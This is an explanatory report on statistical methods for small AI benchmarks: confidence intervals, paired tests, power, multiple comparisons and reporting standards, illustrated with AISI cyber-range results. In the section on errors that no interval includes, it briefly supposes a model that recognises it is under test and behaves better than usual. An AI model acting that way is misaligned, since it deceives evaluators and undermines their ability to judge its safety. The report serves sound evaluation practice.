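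*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the normal interval's coverage was consistently below 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, for 11 cases and a true share of 0.95. The paper favors the related Agresti-Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%.

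The bootstrap is a popular alternative that performs badly in small samples. An analyst draws 20 results at random from the 20 observed, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those scores. For model A, it runs from 0.25 to 0.65, slightly narrower than the normal interval. If a model passes all 20 tasks, every redrawn set also contains only passes, so the interval has no width. Coverage was still poor when Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws for each set of results.

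In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a larger comparison of methods for 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items, so a 20-task benchmark is just above its limit. He describes that limit as a cutoff he needed for his analysis, only loosely based on the simulations.

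None of these methods works properly if tasks come in related groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 10 to 300 questions in groups of five and found that the normal interval had poor coverage in small samples, even with a correction for clustering. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage at every sample size. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests models on games, using repeated trials that share a prompt and a game. Accounting for this made its intervals a median of 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals.

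### Where Miller and Bowyer disagree

Miller recommends the normal interval, but Bowyer and colleagues advise against it when there are "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". Both recommend putting error bars on every score and accounting for related questions. Neither favours the bootstrap, which Miller considers unnecessary when the central limit theorem applies and Bowyer and colleagues consider unreliable where the theorem fails to hold.

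Miller assumes a large number of questions and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. At that size, the methods give nearly the same answer unless the score is extreme. But he also applies his formulas to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, in the range Bowyer and colleagues warn about. For a model that passes 137 of the 164, the normal interval is 78% to 89% and the Wilson interval is 77% to 88%. That one-point difference at each end would rarely change a decision, but for a model that passes 19 of 20 tasks, the lower limits differ by nine points.

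Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. Their argument seems right for a single pass-or-fail score. A standard Python library calculates the Wilson interval in one line, so an evaluator gains nothing by using the normal interval on 20 tasks. Miller's advice to aim for 1,000 questions is harder to follow when each task takes an expert days to write.

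### These tasks or a wider population?

The width of an interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on all potential questions like them.

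Suppose model A would pass the same nine of the twenty tasks on every attempt. Its benchmark accuracy would be 45% with no margin of error, but its generalized accuracy would still have a 95% interval from 26% to 66%. If A's answers varied between attempts, its benchmark accuracy would be uncertain too. With only one attempt at each task, an evaluator can't tell how much A's answers vary, so can't calculate a proper interval for benchmark accuracy.

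Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three widely used benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary of the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual standard error gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on those particular questions), because it includes variation from the choice of questions. The same intervals are valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions), though an evaluator can narrow them by running more trials per question. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, so readers need to know which accuracy a report means.

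The report also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the chance p of passing a question depends on the ability of the AI system and the difficulty of the question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst estimates the abilities and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. In the GPQA-Diamond results, this method gave scores similar to a simple average but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 systems, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI.

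Mixed models can also separate variation between repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions. A group of the systems averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, the systems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating the existing questions in the logic task.

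The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve of difficulties. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check these assumptions, but 20 tasks give little information about the shape of any curve, and the NIST study used much larger benchmarks. Arawjo reports that Keller and colleagues acknowledge that standard interval methods are less useful for very small benchmarks. For a 20-task benchmark with one attempt at each task, a Wilson interval with a clear statement of what it covers is probably as much as the data can support.

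Two recent papers give examples of such a statement. *LatentMD* explains that a different random seed would have selected a different 180 prompts, and that its intervals cover this variation. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models step in to protect someone, collected 30 responses for each combination of model and setting, all about a single scenario. It warns that its intervals describe variation within each combination and do not support conclusions about other scenarios. For a behaviour that never appeared in 30 responses, the interval is 0% to 11.4%, which applies only to the scenario it tested.

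### Errors that no interval includes

An interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they almost never are. A critic could fairly object that a 95% interval therefore gives false reassurance.

One reply is to treat the interval as the minimum uncertainty. Chance alone could move A's score between 26% and 66%, and any bias in the choice of tasks adds further doubt. This is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold, because a test that deliberately covers a wide range of skills can give a more stable score than a random draw of tasks would. A second reply is to report only accuracy on the benchmark. This is honest, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know whether a model can break into networks outside the test. The most complete answer is to write a large pool of tasks and draw the test from it at random, but this is seldom affordable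 for the hardest tasks, and the results still apply only to the pool.

Performance on any set of test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance in use. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST from scholars at a Princeton University centre, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It describes its findings as preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in use.

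Other errors affect the score. If an evaluator gives a model poor instructions or too little time, as with the turn limit in OpenAI's browser test, the score will be too low. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the score will be too high. And if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, it could get through 20,000 tasks without misbehaving. The rule of three would then give a very low upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour, but that limit would apply only to its behaviour under test.

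Adding tasks can make these errors more misleading. Suppose that poor instructions lower model A's chance of passing from 0.55 to 0.45. With 20 tasks, the Wilson interval is wide enough to include 0.55 in about 87% of repeats. With 2,000 tasks, the interval would be about four percentage points wide, centered near 0.45, and would almost never include 0.55.

Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Evaluators can try several ways of instructing a model and read its transcripts for signs that it has noticed the test. They can also keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, to prevent leaked questions from inflating scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An interval is still worth reporting, because chance is a large source of error on 20 tasks. But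 the interval covers only chance, so an evaluator should list the other possible errors beside it.

### Showing the interval

Many charts of AI results have error bars that extend one standard error on either side of the score. For a large sample, such a bar is only about a 68% confidence interval. Model A's bar would run from 34% to 56%, while its 95% Wilson interval runs from 26% to 66%.

Arawjo argues against this practice in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. In his first chart, GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap with the others. When he roughly doubles the error bars to show 95% intervals, they overlap, though overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. He also points out that many charts don't explain their error bars. Anthropic labelled one set "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling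 within problems", without specifying whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report he had found with 95% intervals as error bars was METR's page of time horizons, where the label is clear but the bars are almost too faint to see.

A plus-or-minus sign in text is equally ambiguous unless a few words explain what it means. If the 13 in "63% ± 13%" from the Claude 4 system card is a standard error, the 95% interval is roughly 38% to 88%. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the interval is 50% to 76%.

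The sign also implies that the interval is symmetrical, which good intervals for small samples usually aren't. The Wilson interval for 19 of 20 extends 19 percentage points below the score and only 4 above it. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview has an even more lopsided interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours. Printing both limits is safest, and a chart should draw each side of the interval at its own length. Model A's complete result could be reported as "9 of 20 tasks (45%; 95% Wilson interval 26% to 66%), one attempt per task".

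Even a correct error bar can mislead readers. Arawjo describes experiments, published by Correll and Gleicher in 2014, in which people read bar charts with error bars. They tended to judge values inside the coloured bar as more likely than values just above it, and to treat the end of an error bar as the boundary between possible and impossible values. They drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the colour fades gradually beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo's software draws a version of these plots and leaves out the dot that usually marks the score. For 20 tasks, a fading band represents the evidence fairly, but readers still need the count, which the band doesn't show.

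### When a score is too uncertain to print

Some statistical agencies withhold results that are too imprecise. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rules of the US agency that publishes national health figures. The agency needed rules that software could apply, because many of its reports contain too many percentages for staff to review each one or print an interval beside it.

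| Check, in order | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Sample size below 30 | Withholds the percentage |
| 95% Clopper-Pearson interval at least 30 points wide | Withholds it |
| Interval no more than 5 points wide | Prints it, unless the count is zero or everyone |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide | Prints it if the width is no more than 130% of the percentage itself |

The agency also sends counts of zero to a reviewer if they pass the other checks, because never observing an event can be important. Surveys with a complex design must meet further requirements, including an effective sample size of at least 30. The effective sample size is smaller when people in the sample resemble each other.

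Model A's 9 of 20 fails the first check and would also fail the second, because its Clopper-Pearson interval is about 45 points wide. A score near 45% needs about 50 tasks for a width under 30 points. The 17 of 33 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached on bioweapons questions has enough questions, but its interval is also too wide. GPT-6 Astra's apparent 40 of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4 would pass, with an interval about 13 points wide. The agency would still add a footnote, because the failure rate of 1 in 41 is much less reliable than the success rate. The failure rate's interval is just as wide, which makes it more than five times the size of the rate itself.

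The agency uses Clopper-Pearson, which Bowyer and colleagues find too cautious, because it wants a method that rarely understates uncertainty. That makes sense for a filter, where too much caution means leaving a number out of a large table. But leaving a number out of a safety report could hide a warning. If a model succeeds at 3 of 8 dangerous tasks, readers should know, however wide the interval is.

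Parker and colleagues allow exceptions in shorter reports, where analysts consider each figure individually. The agency can print an estimate that fails the checks if the authors justify it and mark it as unreliable. A system card has few enough scores for its authors to do this for each one. Every score on a 20-task benchmark would need the mark, because 20 tasks are too few to pass the first check.

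## When does a difference between two models mean something?

In the invented example, model B's score is 0.15 higher than model A's. Because both models attempted the same 20 tasks, the margin of error for that difference depends partly on how often they pass and fail the same tasks, so readers can't calculate it from the two scores and n alone.

### Same tasks or different tasks

Suppose that A and B had each attempted a separate random set of 20 tasks. B might then have scored higher because its tasks were easier. The uncertainty of both scores carries over to the gap, so an analyst combines the two standard errors (SE):

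unpaired SE = √(SE of A² + SE of B²)

Both standard errors are about 0.11, so the unpaired standard error of the gap is about 0.16.

If both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and changes the gap much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting the results task by task. In the example, B's result minus A's is 1 on the four tasks that only B passes, −1 on the one task that only A passes, and 0 on the other 15. Miller calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences:

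paired SE = √(sum of (difference − average difference)² / (n − 1) / n)

The average difference is 0.15 and the squared deviations from it sum to 4.55, so the paired standard error is √(4.55/19/20), or about 0.11. This is nearly a third smaller than the unpaired standard error and requires no extra testing.

Miller also gives a version that uses r, the correlation between the two models' results:

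paired SE = √(SE of A² + SE of B² − 2 × r × SE of A × SE of B)

If r is zero, this is the unpaired formula. In the example, r is 0.53. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, so 0.53 is fairly typical.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The formula gives the same result when r is 0.5 and the two scores are similar. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, so this rule of thumb may not hold for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

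Readers can't calculate r from the scores alone. The table shows four ways A could pass 9 of 20 tasks while B passes 12.

| Invented example: tasks only A passes | Tasks only B passes | SE of the gap | Rough 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.22 | −0.28 to 0.58 |

The gap is 0.15 in every row, but its standard error is almost three times as large in the last row as in the first. A developer can show which standard error applies by also reporting how many tasks only A passed and how many only B passed.

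Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how paired intervals can change the conclusion of a comparison. Galleon scores 2.5 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions, and the paired interval for that difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on a coding benchmark and 2.7 points higher on a multilingual one, but both of those intervals include zero. Galleon's lead in mathematics is therefore the only clear difference, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks.

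Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. For a single score, extra attempts can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In a paired comparison, much of that uncertainty cancels out, and most of what remains usually comes from random variation in the models' answers, which extra attempts reduce. In Wang's example, two versions of a model in training were tested on 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. After averaging results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of each model), the gap was 3.5 standard errors.

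### Intervals for small samples

The interval of −0.06 to 0.36 for A and B is a normal approximation, with the same weaknesses as the normal interval for a single score. If B passed four tasks that A failed and A passed none that B failed, the interval would be 0.02 to 0.38, which excludes zero based on only four tasks. If the two models had the same result on every task, the interval would have zero width.

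Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and found that the normal interval contained the true gap too rarely in small samples. The bootstrap also performed poorly. For unpaired comparisons, they tried the t-distribution, a common correction for small samples. Its coverage was better, but in the smallest samples its intervals were more than 1 wide, too wide to be useful for a gap that can only lie between −1 and 1.

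Tango's score interval is a better choice. It contains the values of the true gap that a score test would not reject, much as the Wilson interval does for a single score. According to *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, it was among the best methods in a simulation of paired medical tests. For A and B, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.38.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which also gives the probability that one model is better. If models A and B faced different tasks, an analyst calculates a Beta distribution for each, as for a single score, and draws thousands of pairs of rates, one from each distribution. The probability that B is better is the share of pairs in which B's rate is higher. If A scores 9 out of 20 and B scores 12 out of 20, this probability is 82%.

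Their paired version adds a correlation between the models. It draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation, then weights each by how well it fits the counts in four cells, which show how often both models passed, only the first passed, only the second passed, and neither passed. A simpler paired calculation starts by assuming that every way of dividing the probability among those four cells is equally plausible. For A and B, it gives an 89% probability that B is better and a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.08 to 0.33.

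An 89% probability is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the prior already gave B a 50% chance of being better before the test. The prior also rules out an exact tie. Still, an official deciding whether to treat B as the more dangerous model may find the probability more useful than a verdict of "not significant".

### Testing the tasks on which the models disagree

A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if p is below 0.05.

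The usual test for two models on the same pass-or-fail tasks is McNemar's test. It ignores the 15 tasks on which A and B had the same result, because these don't favour either model. That leaves five discordant tasks, which one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each discordant task would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin flip. B won four of the five. The chance of four or more heads in five flips is 6/32, and doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result for A gives p = 0.375. Equally good models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

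This version of the test is exact because it uses the coin-flip probabilities directly. Five discordant tasks are too few for a significant result, since even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. A 6–0 split gives 2/64, or 0.031. A significant result therefore needs at least six discordant tasks. If all six favour the same model, the gap on 20 tasks is 0.30. If any task favours the other model, the gap must be larger to be significant.

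*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) argues that the exact McNemar test is too strict and advises against ever using it. The paper calculates how often five versions of the test would give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 0.05 level can give false alarms up to 5% of the time. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged only 0.9%, so it misses many real differences.

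They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. For A and B, that probability is 5/32, so p falls from 0.375 to 0.22. The mid-p test's false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of their scenarios. They also accept the original McNemar test, which uses a bell curve and gives p = 0.18 here, for anyone who can tolerate a false alarm rate slightly above 5%. The highest rate they found for that test was 5.4%.

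The table shows how large a lead has to be on 20 tasks for each test to find it significant.

| Tasks won by the weaker model | Tasks the stronger model must win, exact test | Gap on 20 tasks | Tasks the stronger model must win, mid-p test | Gap on 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.40 |

The choice of test can decide whether a difference is statistically significant. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, doctors tested the lungs of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, a sample almost the size of a 20-task benchmark. Seven children developed an airway problem and one recovered from it. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039. The choice of confidence interval can matter in the same way. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to statistical software,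 analyses the same numbers with several methods, all adjusted for small samples. The normal interval excludes zero, but Tango's includes it.

An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results. The McNemar mid-p test is the better default for 20 tasks. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer it in small samples. Readers who want a different test can run it themselves if the report gives how many tasks each model passed that the other failed. For the invented example, a full statement would be "B passed 3 more of the 20 tasks than A (15 percentage points; 95% Tango interval −9 to 38). B alone passed 4 tasks and A alone passed 1 (McNemar mid-p = 0.22)."

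McNemar's test requires one pass or fail per model on each task. If models make several attempts at each task, an evaluator can take the majority result, as *DRBENCHER* (2026) does with three runs of a test that involves looking up facts and calculating with them. But the majority result is the same whether a model passes two attempts out of three or all three. Miller's paired formula uses the average for each task, so it keeps this difference and also works with partial credit.

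### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The difference between models A and B is not significant, but we can't conclude this from the overlap between their 95% Wilson intervals, which are 26% to 66% for A and 39% to 78% for B. Readers often compare two models by checking for this kind of overlap.

If B had passed all nine of A's tasks and six more, it would have scored 15 out of 20. Its interval would be 53% to 89%, which still overlaps with A's. But B would have passed all six discordant tasks, so even the strict exact test would give p = 0.031.

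Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between their scores. If both scores have the same standard error, their normal 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors. At the 5% level, the gap is significant above 2.77 standard errors in an unpaired test and above 1.96 in a paired test with a correlation of 0.5. A gap between 1.96 and 3.92 standard errors could therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap.

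If two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant, at least for normal intervals in large samples. This is true however the two models' scores are correlated, because the standard error of the difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

Wang points out that this is a problem for leaderboards, which give each model a single error bar. The uncertainty of a comparison depends on which two models are compared, so the same model can have a small margin of error against a closely related model and a large one against an unrelated model. Wang suggests that benchmark maintainers measure every pair and publish the results for each question, so that others can make their own comparisons.

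### Ten attempts at one network

Some comparisons can't be paired. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an AI model must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

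The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but this difference is not statistically significant. The attempts aren't paired, so Fisher's exact test applies and McNemar's doesn't. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the nine successes would be scattered at random between the two groups of ten. Six or more would fall in the newer checkpoint's group 18.5% of the time, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.37. Against 3 of 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for a significant result.

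Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals based on Fisher's test are wider than necessary, especially in small samples. Their Bayesian method for unpaired comparisons gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has a higher success rate on this network. An improvement is therefore likely, but the 20 attempts don't rule out luck.

All 20 attempts were also on the same task, so even 1,000 attempts by each checkpoint could only show that the newer one was better at attacking this network.

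AISI also tested both checkpoints on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never finished. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives p = 0.21. Neither network's result is significant alone, but the newer checkpoint did better on both. AISI also counts how many steps a model completes, and the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones". Step counts give more information than pass or fail, because they distinguish an attempt that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 2. But an analyst can't treat the steps as 32 separate tasks, since a model that gets stuck never reaches the later ones.

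Fisher's test would be the wrong choice for A and B because it doesn't account for the pairing. For scores of 9 and 12 out of 20, it gives p = 0.53, while the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.375.

### Does a safeguard help one model more than another?

Some safety questions involve four scores. To find out whether a safeguard helps one model more than another, an evaluator might measure how often each model gives harmful answers with and without it. The result is a difference of differences, the drop in one model's rate of harmful answers minus the drop in the other's.

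Each additional score adds uncertainty to the comparison. If the four scores are independent and all close to 0.5 on 20 tasks, each has a variance of 0.25/20, or 0.0125. The variances add up to 0.05, which gives a standard error of √0.05, or about 0.22. The 95% interval extends about 44 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the safeguard reduced harmful answers by 30 points in one model and 10 in the other, the 20-point difference would be less than one standard error. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 384 tasks per score.

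Using the same 20 tasks for all four scores helps reduce the standard error. The evaluator calculates the difference of differences for each task, which can range from −2 to 2, and applies Miller's paired formula to the 20 results. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.16. This is still as large as the unpaired standard error for a simple comparison of A and B.

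A common mistake is to test each model separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose that, on 20 requests per model, the safeguard stops six harmful answers from model C and four from model D, and causes no new ones. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.031 for C and 0.125 for D, so only C's result is significant at the 0.05 level. But the two effects differ by only two requests, or 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the effects are independent. The results give no good reason to think that the safeguard helps C more than D.

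The answer can also depend on whether a change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. If a safeguard cuts harmful answers from 90% to 60% in one model and from 30% to 20% in another, its effect is larger in the first model in percentage points (30 against 10), but it removes a third of the harmful answers in both. An evaluator should choose between these measures before seeing the results.

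### How large a gap can twenty tasks detect?

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a difference that really exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs for a given power. With the usual choices of a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²A/m + σ²B/m) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest true gap the evaluator wants to detect, and m is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. The term ω² is the variance across tasks of the gap between the two models' chances of passing. Each σ² term is the variance of one model's answers on the same task, averaged over tasks. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

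Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable difference. With one attempt per task, the whole bracket equals the variance of the task-by-task differences, which is about 0.24 for A and B. On 20 tasks, δ is 2.80 × √(0.24/20), or about 0.31. The true gap between two such models would have to be about 31 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 15-point gap with the same probability would take about 84 tasks.

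In Miller's main example, the models' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5. He sets ω² to 1/9, ignores variation in the answers, and finds that detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. He therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation seems to contain an error. Each model's variance is 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the number of questions should be 727. But 1,000 may still be too few. Wang's rule of thumb puts the bracketed term at about 0.25 for a model that scores near 50% with one attempt per question, and detecting 3 points would then take about 2,200 questions.

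The table uses the corrected figure and adds the variation in answers from Miller's illustration, where σ² is 1/6 for each model.

| Tasks | Minimum detectable gap, 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points | 21 points |
| 50 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

The single-attempt figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the results of these imaginary models agree less than those of leading models usually do. Even so, the table shows that ten attempts at each of 20 tasks can detect a smaller gap than one attempt at each of 50. An evaluator who can't add more tasks should at least repeat the ones available.

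All these figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for 20 tasks. Fagerland and colleagues calculated power directly for the mid-p test. For 80% power, that test needed an average of 104 pairs to detect a gap of 15 points, 43 for 25 points and 24 for 35 points. The exact test needed 113, 49 and 27. They warn that these are averages over 15 combinations of settings and shouldn't be used to plan a particular study. The averages still indicate that 20 tasks are enough only for very large gaps.

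Low power also means that a developer who reports only significant differences will consistently exaggerate them. Suppose B really is 15 points better than A, with the same chances of disagreement as in the example. On a new set of 20 tasks, the exact test would find a significant difference only about one time in ten, and the mid-p test about 18% of the time. The exact test requires a gap of at least 30 points on 20 tasks, so every significant result in B's favour would show at least twice the true difference.

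Once several models pass some of a benchmark's tasks, chance affects which tasks each one passes, and an evaluator needs ordinary statistics to compare them. Some people defend small benchmarks by arguing that their tasks are too hard to pass by luck. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem, where nobody objects that the sample size is one. But the argument works only when success is so unlikely that most tests would produce no successes, and so no information.

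### Comparing many models at once

Comparing every pair among six models takes 15 tests. If all six models were equally good and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The tests aren't independent, because the pairs share models, but the risk still grows with the number of comparisons.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. With 15 comparisons, p has to be below 0.0033. On a 20-task benchmark, the exact McNemar test would then require ten discordant tasks that all favour the same model. That is a gap of 50 points, and few pairs of models worth comparing are that far apart.

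*SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about individual characters in text, applies this correction across 18 combinations of task and prompt for each pair of models. Two Qwen models of the same size differed significantly on only three of the 18. The test was stricter than necessary because *SyntaxBench* used McNemar's test with a "continuity correction". Fagerland and colleagues found this version about as conservative as the exact test and also advise against it.

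The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 15 comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/15, the second with 2 × 0.05/15 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that is within its limit. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses this method to compare models on idioms in Moroccan Arabic. Most pairs of models still differed significantly after the correction, and those that didn't mostly had nearly equal scores.

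Other papers leave the p-values uncorrected. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) tests a way for models to exchange information without text. It compares four variants of its method with an earlier one on four benchmarks and marks nine of the 16 results as significant, stating that these marks are uncorrected. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0031. Six of the nine results have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant. Two have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not, and the ninth might or might not. The tests are also one-sided, so they check only for an improvement. This halves the p-values compared with a two-sided test when the new method is ahead.

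Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real differences harder to find. This is a drawback in safety work, and with 20 tasks the statistical power is already low. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new model against its predecessor on the benchmark that triggers stronger safeguards. That comparison needs no correction. The report can present the other comparisons as exploratory, and should state how many the evaluator made, including those left out of the tables.

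### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally safe"

A small benchmark will usually find no significant difference between two models even when there is one, so a developer can't use a nonsignificant result on 20 tasks to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. The interval for the difference between A and B includes zero, but it also includes a lead for B of more than 35 points.

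Two models with identical scores may still differ in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. The observed difference is zero, but its rough 95% interval runs from −40 to +40 percentage points.

In safety tests, both models often behave well on all 20 tasks. There are then no discordant tasks, so the paired standard error is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1. But good behaviour on all 20 tasks is compatible with a true misbehaviour rate from zero to about 14%, so one model could still be much less safe than the other.

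To claim that two models are equally safe, an evaluator has to show that any difference between them is acceptably small. Medical researchers face a similar task in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. They decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. If it doesn't, the trial hasn't shown that the new treatment is good enough, even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

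The method of calculating the interval also matters, because an interval that is too narrow makes the claim too easy to support. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* describes a comparison of eleven methods for unpaired differences, mostly with samples of 5 to 50. Newcombe's interval, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two scores, contained the true difference more reliably than the simple methods.

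An evaluator might accept a new model that succeeds at dangerous tasks up to 10 percentage points more often than the old one. If the two models are in fact equal and score near 50%, the evaluator needs about 196 tasks, by Wang's rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the smallest increase the evaluator could rule out with the same reliability is about 31 points, and few people would call two models that far apart equally safe.

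## What do reporting standards require, and what do developers report?

Readers can make these calculations only if evaluators publish the numbers needed. The basic ones are how many tasks the model attempted, how often it attempted each one and how uncertain the score is. The proposed standard STREAM has an explicit rule for reporting each of these, while much of the other guidance leaves them to the evaluator's judgement.

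### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well the model did, what they compared its performance with and what they concluded. A single test normally has to meet at most 23 of the criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three criteria apply if people grade the answers, and three different ones apply if another AI model does.

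The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, which showed where the wording was unclear.

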